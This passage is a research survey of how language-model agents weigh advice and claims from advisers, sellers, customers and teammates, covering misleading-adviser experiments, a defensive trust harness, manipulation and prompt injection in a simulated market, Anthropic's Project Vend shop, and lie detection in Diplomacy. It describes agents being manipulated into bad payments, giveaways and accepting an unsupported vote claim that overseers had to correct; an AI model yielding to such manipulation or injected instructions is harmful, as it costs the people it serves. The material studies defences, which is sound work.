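The models wrote more reasoning text when they solved a puzzle despite a misleading adviser than when they solved it alone. They generally wrote less when the adviser made them fail a puzzle they could otherwise solve. The deceived models seem to have relied on the adviser instead of reasoning for themselves. But a model that believes it has a good plan has less to work out, so the shorter reasoning may be a result of being fooled rather than its cause.

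### Good advice, bad advice and no advice

A later version of the study switched to three tasks that agents might do in practice. In the first, the agent follows links to find a safe download while avoiding malware. In the second, it picks the best of several second-hand listings, some of which look too good to be true. In the third, it chooses which of four proposed code changes to merge, when some leave security holes. The table gives the average success rates of six models over the three tasks.

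| Model | Alone | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |

On average, the models succeeded 71% of the time alone, 31% with a misleading adviser and 91% with a helpful one. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 42 points with misleading advice but gained only 3 with helpful advice. The differences between models are uncertain because the web-navigation scores with advice vary in steps of 25 points, which suggests only a few runs per model.

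The researchers also had the models estimate how good each recommended action was, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the models gave −0.47 to the actions that misleading advisers wanted and +0.54 to those that helpful advisers wanted. All six models rated the good actions clearly higher. They had the information they needed to reject much of the bad advice, but did not use it when an adviser was arguing for a bad action. Similarly, Pradhan and Goley found that models could spot the impossible statistics in isolation but then relied on them in a chat.

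### Judging the advice away from the adviser

That finding suggests a remedy, which *Under the Influence* calls a *vigilance harness*. A harness is ordinary software around a model that controls what the model sees and what happens to its answers. This one works roughly as follows:

1. In a separate context, the model evaluates the action that the adviser recommends.
2. The harness uses the result to update an estimate of the adviser's intentions. An adviser that keeps recommending actions the model considers bad comes to look malicious.
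3. A threshold determines how much trust the adviser must earn before the agent relies on it. By default, the threshold reflects how often the agent succeeds on its own, because an agent that does well alone has less to gain from advice.

This is close to what an ideal receiver would do with a sender of unknown motives, and it produces an explicit reliability estimate that a researcher can read. The comparison below also includes the simpler remedy of warning the model in its instructions that the adviser may be malicious.

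| Condition | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, no protection | 31% | 91% |
| Advice with a warning | 49% | 76% |
| Advice with the harness | 67% | 74% |
| No advice | 71% | 71% |

The harness more than doubled the success rate under misleading advice and worked better than the warning, but it used more computation. With the harness at its default setting, agents performed about as well as they would with no adviser (last two rows).

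The harness's value depends on how many of the advisers are helpful. If half of them were misleading, agents with the harness would succeed about 70% of the time, agents that ignored all advice 71%, and unprotected agents 61%. Unprotected agents do best once more than about two-thirds of advisers are helpful. Agents with the harness do best only in a narrow range just below two-thirds.

This understates how well the idea can work, because the default threshold was too strict for two of the tasks. When the researchers also tried a fixed threshold of 0.5, agents merging code succeeded 55% of the time with misleading advisers and 100% with helpful ones, compared with 67% alone. In the shopping task, the figures were 58% and 93%, compared with 68% alone. With equal numbers of both kinds of adviser, these agents would clearly beat agents that ignored advice, so the harness was distinguishing between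 the advisers. However, nobody could have known that 0.5 was a good choice before seeing the results.

Web navigation went badly at that threshold (46% and 33%, compared with 79% alone). The models valued even the right links at only 0.05 on average, probably because every page on the route looked dangerous, and so a helpful adviser looked suspicious too.

The harness therefore depends on how well the model can evaluate actions itself. In Sokoban, where the models overrated the bad moves, the simple warning protected them better than the harness. Yu and colleagues' trained reliability estimator had the same weakness when a sender knew something the receiver didn't.

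The study also gives advisers no incentives that a player could learn about and reason from. Each adviser's instructions make it either helpful or malicious throughout. A player can detect a malicious adviser only from the quality of its advice or from a warning.

### Fake credentials in a simulated market

In a market, a buyer's agent hears from many senders at once and has to choose among them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market. Assistant agents looked for a meal or a contractor for customers, and service agents answered for the businesses. An assistant could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities at the lowest price.

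The researchers then added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. They tried false awards and certificates, invented reviews and popularity figures, and alarming claims about competitors. They also tried *prompt injection*, text written to look like instructions to the agent. They measured how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to influence. False credentials and invented popularity drew extra payments from the two small models, and prompt injection often captured all the payments. All of these models are now old.

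The stronger models' resistance is good for their users, but it is weak evidence that they can recognise a false credential. A customer's score depended only on the price and on getting the right items and amenities. Even a real restaurant award didn't affect the score, so an agent that ignored all awards did the right thing without judging whether any were real. The experiment also had no honest businesses with real awards for comparison, and no customers who cared about a quality they couldn't observe directly.

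A second result makes the payments harder to interpret. When several businesses made offers, every model chose the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. Sonnet 4.5, the model that resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some conditions. An agent that accepts the first suitable offer has little use for claims about quality, so some of the apparent resistance to persuasion may be a failure to compare offers.

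It also means a business could gain more by answering quickly than by lying about its awards. Speed would be a poor signal of quality, because a bad restaurant's agent can reply as fast as a good one's.

### A shop whose customers lie for fun

People who want something from an agent can invent tactics that the designers of simulated senders didn't think of. Anthropic found this when it let an agent, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shelves.

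In the first round, in spring 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced it would end the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

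Most of these episodes involve requests, which a shopkeeper can grant without believing anything false. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a clearer case of misplaced belief from the second round, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius held a vote to name a new "CEO" agent that would supervise it. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name, and Claudius accepted the claim. It then confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. The project's overseers had to step in.

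The employee could have made the claim just as easily if nobody had voted for the name, so the claim alone deserved little weight. Claudius could have checked it by asking the supposed voters.

Claudius and its supervisor were just as quick to accept true statements. Both were ready to agree to buy and sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The supervisor cancelled the deal at once. That was the right decision, but it is weak evidence of good judgment, because the agents might have accepted an invented law too.

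Adding the supervisor did not solve the problem. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Having a second agent review a decision is much less useful when that agent is likely to make the same mistake.

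Fixed procedures worked better. Anthropic had Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and gave it a tool for collecting payment before it placed an order. When customers paid first, Claudius did not need to judge whether their promises to pay were credible.

The business became more profitable in the second round, but we can't attribute this to better judgment of what customers said, because the model, the instructions, the tools and the number of shops all changed during the same months. Anthropic also reports that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Nobody counted how many true and false claims Claudius heard, or how many of each it believed, so we have only the stories that people chose to retell.

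The shop does provide evidence of failures that no experimenter had scripted. The vote went wrong through a chain of small errors that began with an unsupported claim and ended with a change of management. The experiments above could hardly have produced such a chain, because each gives the receiver a fixed task and allows it only a few kinds of action.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the set-up in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. So the improvement in the office did not carry over to new people who were trying hard to exploit the agent.

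Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco, with a budget of $100,000 and two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). The founders say they monitor every interaction. Records of these interactions could supply the comparison that Project Vend lacked, if someone established which of the claims Luna heard were true. Researchers could also replay an exchange with one detail changed. For the disputed vote, they could attach a list of the voters to the same claim and see whether the agent responds differently.

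## Learning from a partner's track record

In most of the experiments so far, the receiver met each sender once, or the researchers told it how reliable the sender had been. Agents that work together repeatedly have to build up a record of each other's reliability themselves and then decide how to use it, for example whether to stop checking a teammate's work.

### Trust as a reduction in checking

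Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measures trust by how much less an agent spends on checking its teammates. Four agents, A to D, play a series of escape-room games. The team needs a four-part password, and each agent knows only its own part, which is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it sees which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve a teammate's puzzle, or volunteer a complete password.

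A correct password frees all the survivors, who keep their remaining coins, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random, so endless checking is also dangerous. Agents A, B and C run on the model under test, while D follows a script that specifies when to give a wrong answer.

Some models check more than others regardless of the circumstances, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless copy of itself, which starts every game with no record of earlier ones. The table shows how many checks the team made per game, counting only games in which D's answer was right.

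| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models checked a reliable team roughly 60% to 85% less. The two smaller models changed their checking less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4-mini's reduction is statistically significant.

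Only part of this reduction came from checking D less. Multiplying the number of checks per game by the share that went to D's puzzle, which Chen also reports, gives the approximate number of checks on D. For Opus, this fell from about 1.2 per game to 0.2. For GPT-5.1, it fell only from 0.20 to 0.06, so nearly all of its reduction came from checking the other agents less, which were copies of itself. The measure therefore reflects trust in the whole team more than trust in one partner.

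Some of the reduction in checking may come from faster play rather than trust. One Opus agent noted in its reasoning that everyone now escaped in a single round, and a team that has learned to finish quickly has fewer rounds in which to check anything.

### After a partner's mistake

Checking rose again when D failed in games 4 and 5 after three good games. Opus made 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33, and Sonnet made 2.87 instead of 2.20. A single failure in the first game mostly kept trust from forming. Opus and GPT-5.1 then checked at rates between their trusting and memoryless levels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as if it had no record of earlier games. Sonnet's total did not change.

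The models also differed in whom they checked. After the single early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet aimed about 25% at D, the same as without memory, and Chen concludes that they re-check the whole team. But Opus had aimed only 12% of its checks at D when D was always right, so it did single D out somewhat compared with that condition. When D failed in both of the first two games, both Claude models clearly targeted it, with 53% and 57% of their checks.

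The timing of the failures mattered too. When D failed in games 1 and 5 instead of games 1 and 2, Opus aimed only 37% of its checks at D and Sonnet only 24%, although the total number of checks hardly changed. An ideal learner would not react this way, because only the number of failures matters if D's reliability is fixed, and the more recent failure should count for more if it drifts. Chen suggests that the agents remember their partner as a short story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable". Another possible reason is that agents must infer D's errors from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death, and a team that has relaxed by game 5 may be less likely to trace the problem to D.

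The effect of clustering is also less general than Chen's summary suggests. When D's two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at D, less than when the failures were spread out. That average includes the three games before the first failure, but the share was still 39% in the last three games, compared with 55% when D had failed at the start.

Chen also finds that trust returns more slowly after a failure than it forms with a clean record, but this need not be a bias. Suppose an agent has no initial opinion of D and estimates its chance of failing as (failures + 1) / (games + 2). With a clean record, the estimate falls below 25% after three games. If D fails in the first game, the estimate falls below 25% only after six more games without a failure.

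### When a check is worth its price

Whether 25% is low enough to stop checking depends on what the agent loses by checking. Consider an agent with four coins that is ready to volunteer and doubts only D's part of the password. Let *p* be the probability that D is wrong. Volunteering now is worth 4(1 − *p*) coins on average. Checking first leaves three coins for certain, so checking is better only if *p* is above 25%. But checking also uses up a round, and if no other agent volunteers in that round, a team of four loses one member at random. This lowers the value of checking to 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 coins and raises the threshold to 44%.

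The more capable models were therefore probably right to check less. GPT-5.1, which checked least, earned 3.80 of a possible 4 coins per game with a reliable D and had the highest score in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 0.86, and 99% of its deaths in the games with a failing D came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That conclusion depends on the game's rules, which penalize delay heavily and leave only easy sums to check. Even in this game, a policy that works well with a reliable D can fail when D makes mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 3.79 to 1.92 when D got the first two games wrong.

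A check is also wasted effort, however small, if no result could change the agent's action, as *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves. Suppose a partner's work has a 20% chance of being faulty, redoing it takes 1 unit of effort, and a check gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The chance of a fault falls to 2.7% if the work passes the check and rises to 69% if it fails.

If the loss from using faulty work is less than 1/0.69, or about 1.4, the agent should use the work even if it fails the check. If the loss is more than 1/0.027, or about 37, the agent should redo the work even if it passes. The check can affect the decision only when the loss is between those two figures, so an imperfect check can be useless when the stakes are very high.

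### Finding the best action over several rounds

Chen's experiment has no calculated best policy to compare the models with. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios that do. In each one, a model makes three decisions in a row about imperfect partners, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. The prompt states every probability and cost, so a program can work out the best action at each step:

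Q(*h*, *a*) = expected cost of *a* now + Σ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × V(*h*, *a*, *o*)

V(*h*) = the smallest Q(*h*, *a*) among the available actions

Here *h* is everything the agent knows so far, *a* is an action and *o* is what the agent might observe next. The cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of everything that follows, assuming the agent always chooses well from then on. The program starts with the last decision, after which no costs remain, and works backwards.

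In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good and is otherwise weak. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. A failure costs the agent 4 on the first job, 8 on the second and 12 on the third. The agent can instead pay for a backup that never fails, at 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 respectively, but then it learns nothing about the partner from that job. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's quality at X, making it equally likely to be good or weak.

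If the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds, the probability that the partner is good at X rises from 0.7 to 0.875. Allowing for the possible update lowers this to 0.725, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the third job. Delegating that job then costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, slightly less than the backup. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the third would cost 5.88 on average, so the agent should pay for the backup. The result of the second job should make no difference, because skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

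The expected total cost is 6.63 if the agent delegates the first job and 7.54 if it pays for the backup. Delegating therefore saves 0.91, of which 0.68 is immediate and 0.23 comes from what the agent learns about the partner. If the first backup cost only 1.0, it would be cheaper in the short run than delegating, which has an expected immediate cost of 1.12. Delegating would still be better overall because of what the agent learns.

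### The right direction and the wrong amount

The table gives the main results. The second column counts scenarios with all three decisions right. The other columns cover tests described below.

| Model | Scenarios fully right | History pairs fully right (of 36) | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Chose to learn from work (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 35 | 26 | 12 |
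| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 34 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 29 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 31 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 29 | 14 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came close to perfect, so a language model can make these decisions well. Qwen came last partly because of formatting. An answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario, so Qwen never got to make 98 later decisions. Each unreadable answer can remove at most two later decisions, so at least 49 of Qwen's 324 scenarios failed for this reason.

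Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories. The two histories in each pair differ only in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence arose. The best action differs between the two histories in 31 pairs and is the same in the other five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their action in all 31 pairs and kept it in all five, but in some pairs one or both of the actions they chose were wrong.

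In one pair, a partner has worked under a default contract and either passed or failed a quality check. The agent should keep the default contract after a pass and switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. Both adjusted in the right direction but chose too much protection each time. An experimenter who checked only whether their behaviour changed would have missed this error.

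### Paying for information and overlooking it

In 74 of the scenarios, the agent could first pay to test one of two partners. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of them and a mistake in the other 32. Six of the seven models often bought tests they did not need.

One example involves an archive team that can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. With the best decisions afterwards, the expected total cost is 10.0086 without the test and 10.2624 with it, including the fee. The test's benefit before the fee is therefore

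10.0086 − (10.2624 − 0.30) = 0.0462

The test would cost the agent 0.30 and save it less than 0.05, yet every model except Sol bought it. This mistake raises the total cost by only about 2.5%, so a low rate of correct decisions doesn't necessarily mean heavy losses. But 61 of the 108 needless tests had no benefit at all, because no result would have improved the later decisions.

Some models made the opposite mistake as well. Haiku skipped 8 of the 42 worthwhile tests and Qwen skipped 5.

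The models often passed up chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed something useful about a partner. In one, an agent could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers for an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser for 1.860. Reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked, while relying on one shows whether that adviser was right. Relying on one adviser therefore adds 0.023 to the expected immediate cost but reduces the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku did so in all 15.

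Sonnet recognised the value of information when the scenario labelled it as an audit. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it bought the worthwhile audit every time but never chose the equally informative way of dividing the work. The number of tests an agent buys is therefore a poor measure of how well it learns about its partners.

### Supplying the right probabilities

If a model acts badly because it has misjudged its partner, giving it the correct estimate should fix the problem. Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and gave the models the exact probabilities that each partner was good or weak, updated after every observation. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. Across all seven models, 18 decisions improved and 10 got worse in the 396 comparisons where both answers were readable and the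 history was the same.

Most of the decisions were right both times, so this test had little room to show an effect. The researchers ran each scenario only once per condition, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs of the same model. Still, knowing the exact odds did not guarantee a good decision.

A longer simulation shows a wider gap between diagnosis and action. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems came and went, such as a failing supplier whose scorecard always rated it one grade too high. Each week, the model placed an order and wrote down what it thought was happening. The researchers scored its costs on a scale where 0 matches the performance of a simple rule that ignores the warning signs, and 1 matches that of a program that gets the same information as the model and updates its beliefs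 by Bayes's rule.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of the four scored worse than the rule that ignored every sign, even though they noticed problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often in weeks they had diagnosed correctly. This suggests that they overpaid for protection, as the models in the contract example did.

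Deb and Krishnan attribute the shortfall to acting badly on correct beliefs, but some of it may come from poor estimates. The comparison program was given the true probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. A model can name the right problem and still misjudge how long it will last.

Other studies have found a similar gap in simpler settings. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model identified the right option to try next in its written reasoning 89% of the time, but often chose a different one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the gap remains even when a model has already stated its belief.

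### Working out who has been right

Chu and Huang told the models whether a partner had succeeded. In many real settings, no one provides this feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn little without it. With feedback, participants came to follow an always-correct AI adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the always-correct adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

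*Epistemic Context Learning* tested whether language models can manage without feedback. A model sees four peers' answers to five earlier questions, but not the correct answers, and then their answers to a new question. In the harder version, one peer is right every time and the other three are always wrong. The method splits the task into two steps:

1. The model reads only the history and ends its summary by naming the most trustworthy peer. In training, it earns a reward of 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise.
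2. The model reads its own summary, the new question and the peers' new answers. In training, it earns a separate reward for a correct final answer.

The first step hides the new question so that the model has to judge its peers by their history. When the researchers trained a small model to do everything at once with both rewards, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73% to 62%, because it learned to guess the best peer from the current answers instead.

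The table shows results for five models that saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning. The researchers trained only the two Qwen models; the others followed the two steps without training. Picking a peer at random would be right 25% of the time. The last three columns give the accuracy of the final answers on the general questions.

| Model | Named best peer, general questions | Named best peer, hard science | Accuracy without history | Accuracy with history | Accuracy when best peer errs |
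|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 97% | 53% | 70% | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 87% | 40% | 71% | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 90% | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 93% | 84% | 98% | 67% |

On general questions, even the small models nearly always found the reliable peer. On hard science questions, small models did much worse than large ones. Qwen 3-8B identified the reliable peer in 16 of 40 cases, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. This makes sense because a model has to know some of the answers to tell who got them right.

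Because of this dependence, a model that marks its peers against its own answers will trust a peer that shares its mistakes. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) defined a peer's trustworthiness as how often it had agreed with the model in the past. This measures the peer's similarity to the model, which is the same as reliability only if the model is usually right.

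The task also makes the estimate unusually easy, since one peer is perfect and the others perform very badly. If one peer were right 80% of the time and another 60%, even a receiver that marked every answer correctly would find the better peer ahead after five questions only 64% of the time. The two would be tied 21% of the time, and the worse peer would be ahead the rest of the time.

Knowing the history improved the final answers of all five models on the general questions, but most could have gained more. The best peer was always right, so a model that copied the peer it named as best would have been right whenever it named the correct one. GPT-5-mini named the correct peer 99% of the time but scored only 88%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%, matching how often it named the correct peer.

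For the last column, the researchers made the trusted peer wrong on the new question and at least one other peer right. Gemini's accuracy fell to 67%, well below its 86% with no peers, while GPT-5-mini's was 79%, close to its 80% with no peers. By these figures, Gemini's heavier reliance on the trusted peer gives better accuracy as long as that peer is wrong on fewer than about 45% of new questions. A record of five correct answers out of five suggests a much lower error rate, so GPT-5-mini was probably too cautious, at least with a peer that had no reason to deceive it.

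The drop also shows that the two-step method made models use the history. Small models trained in the ordinary way, with two peers whose reasoning they could read, did almost as well when the peers swapped roles on the last question. They had learned to judge the peers' current answers and mostly ignored their history.

### Keeping the record outside the model

A system can also keep the record in ordinary software, where a researcher can read it. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave each member of a team a score that starts at 0.5 and changes after every question:

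new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one, the contribution is the agent's share in producing that answer, and η sets how fast the score changes. If η is 0.5 and an agent contributed 40% of a completely wrong answer, its score falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The system then weights the agents' answers by their scores, or gives the scores to another model that writes the final answer.

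In the main tests, three of the five agents were trying to mislead the team. Scoring raised accuracy in most combinations of model and task, often by 5 to 20 percentage points, though in one it lowered accuracy by 7 points. On school mathematics problems, a simple majority vote did better than scoring, even though most of the voters were hostile. Some of the hostile agents had switched to the correct answer during the discussion.

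The scores are only as good as the judge that assigns the rewards and contributions, which was GPT-4o mini in most tests. Replacing it with a much smaller model reduced one team's accuracy by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is strong enough to mark the answers, it may be simpler to let it answer the questions. The scores also aren't strictly reliability estimates, because a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the agent is right 80% of the time.

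Weights have a further limitation, which is that they show whom to trust most but not whether anyone is worth consulting. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, added that second decision. Their system estimates the probability that each adviser is right on the current question and the probability that the model would be right alone. It updates both from past answers that someone has verified. The model consults its advisers only if

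*T* × *ρ* + (1 − *T*) × (*κ* − *δ*) ≥ *κ*

Here *T* is the estimated reliability of the best adviser, *κ* is the model's chance of being right alone, *ρ* is its chance of being right with trustworthy advice, and *δ* is how much bad advice lowers its chance. A model that is right 70% of the time alone, 90% with good advice and 50% with bad advice should consult the adviser if *T* is at least 0.5. If it is instead right 85% of the time alone, still 90% with good advice and 65% with bad advice, *T* must be at least 0.8.

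Feng and colleagues tested the system on questions the models found hard, while replacing more and more of the advisers' answers with misleading ones. Working alone, Qwen3-14B was right 66.5% of the time. When it read the advisers' answers without the system, its accuracy fell from 69.8% with no misleading answers to 50.6% when all were misleading. With the system, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.6%, and the share of questions on which it consulted any adviser fell from 90% to 21%. When the researchers kept the weights but made the model consult advisers on every question, it eventually did worse than it did alone.

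The system therefore uses a fixed rule to turn a reliability estimate into a decision, and the model does not have to work out that rule. But the rule does not account for what an adviser stands to gain. The patient enemy in Sobel's reputation model would earn an excellent score and keep it until the one occasion when lying would benefit it.

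## Lies, promises and threats in negotiation and hidden-role games

In the board game Diplomacy, players commonly stay honest with a partner until a single lie would benefit them. Seven players each control a European power and try to capture 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate in private pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously. Players can break their promises, but the others can soon tell from the orders who did. Researchers can also check what players say in hidden-role games such as Among Us, because the game program records every player's role and movements. In both kinds of game, players have a reason to lie, and believing the wrong person puts the listener at a disadvantage.

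### How Cicero weighed a promise

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, an agent that Meta entered anonymously in an online league in 2022. Over 40 games it scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Cicero is old by now, but it handles promises in an unusually explicit way.

Cicero did not classify messages as honest or deceptive. It predicted what each player would do, roughly as follows:

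1. A model trained on human games read the board and the conversation and gave each possible set of orders a probability.
2. A planning algorithm raised the probability of orders that would benefit the player giving them.
3. Cicero chose orders that did well against these predictions and stayed fairly consistent with what it had said.

The second step used this rule, repeated many times because each player's best orders depend on everyone else's:

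predicted probability ∝ probability given the conversation × e^(value to that player / λ)

A smaller λ gives more weight to the player's own interest. Suppose an ally promises support, the first step gives a 90% chance that it will keep its word, and λ is 0.01. If betrayal would gain the ally nothing, the prediction stays at 90%. If betrayal would raise the ally's expected score by 0.02, the prediction falls to 55%, and at 0.04 it falls to 14%. The promise still affects the prediction, because if the conversation had suggested only a 50% chance of support, a gain of 0.02 would have reduced it to 12%.

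In one published example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce, and England's reply differed across three versions. In the first, England agreed to withdraw if Cicero's fleet did the same. Cicero predicted an 85% chance of withdrawal and pulled back. In the second, England replied that it couldn't trust France. Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90%, attacked Edinburgh with its fleet and left its armies on the coast to defend. In the third, England asked Cicero to vacate two more territories. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable. These chosen illustrations don't measure how often Cicero judged promises correctly.

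Cicero planned its orders first and wrote messages to fit them, which made it largely honest. It also filtered out messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would lower its expected score, for example by revealing an attack.

### What its victories left out

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero playing the remaining powers. The human players knew they faced a bot. They recorded their planned orders before talking, marked their own lies and flagged messages they suspected.

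Cicero won 20 of the games, but this is weak evidence of how well it read messages. In separate games among copies of Cicero, being able to exchange messages about moves added about 0.2 supply centres to a copy's result (interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8.

Cicero was harder to persuade than people were. It changed its plan to follow 8.6% of the orders people suggested to it, while people did so for 21.1% of the orders they suggested to each other. The comparison doesn't separate helpful suggestions from harmful ones, so the difference could reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

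The human players were poor judges of honesty. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Cicero broke a commitment in only 0.76% of its messages to people, while people broke one in 1.5% of their messages to each other. The rates of broken commitments are rough, because only about half of those the automatic detector found were real. The players' own annotations are better evidence. People marked 45 of their messages to each other as lies. The recipients flagged 162 messages as suspected lies, including five of those 45. Flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

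### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector called CTRL-D to warn players about such lies. It uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well each player will do after a given combination of orders. For each proposal, CTRL-D calculates three differences:

- *Bait* is what the listener gains by accepting the proposal instead of keeping to its own plan, if the sender does as promised.
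- *Switch* is what a listener that accepts loses if the sender betrays it instead of keeping the promise.
- *Edge* is what a treacherous sender gains if the listener accepts instead of keeping to its own plan.

In the paper's opening example, Italy tells France that its army in Tyrolia will move to Munich, a German city. France believes this and loses Burgundy, and later Marseilles, to Germany. France could have defended Burgundy if it had detected the lie. The paper gives no values for this case, so suppose the position is worth the following to France.

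| | Italy attacks Munich | Italy does not |
|---|---|---|
| France leaves Burgundy exposed | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| France guards Burgundy | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The bait is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 and the switch is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. If betrayal is worth 0.17 to Italy when Burgundy is exposed and 0.15 when France guards it, the edge is 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02. All three values are positive, so the offer is attractive, dangerous if false, and profitable for a liar. The paper does give values for another case, in which Austria asks Italy for support in Serbia while planning to attack Trieste. There the bait is 0.054, the switch 0.102 and the edge 0.011.

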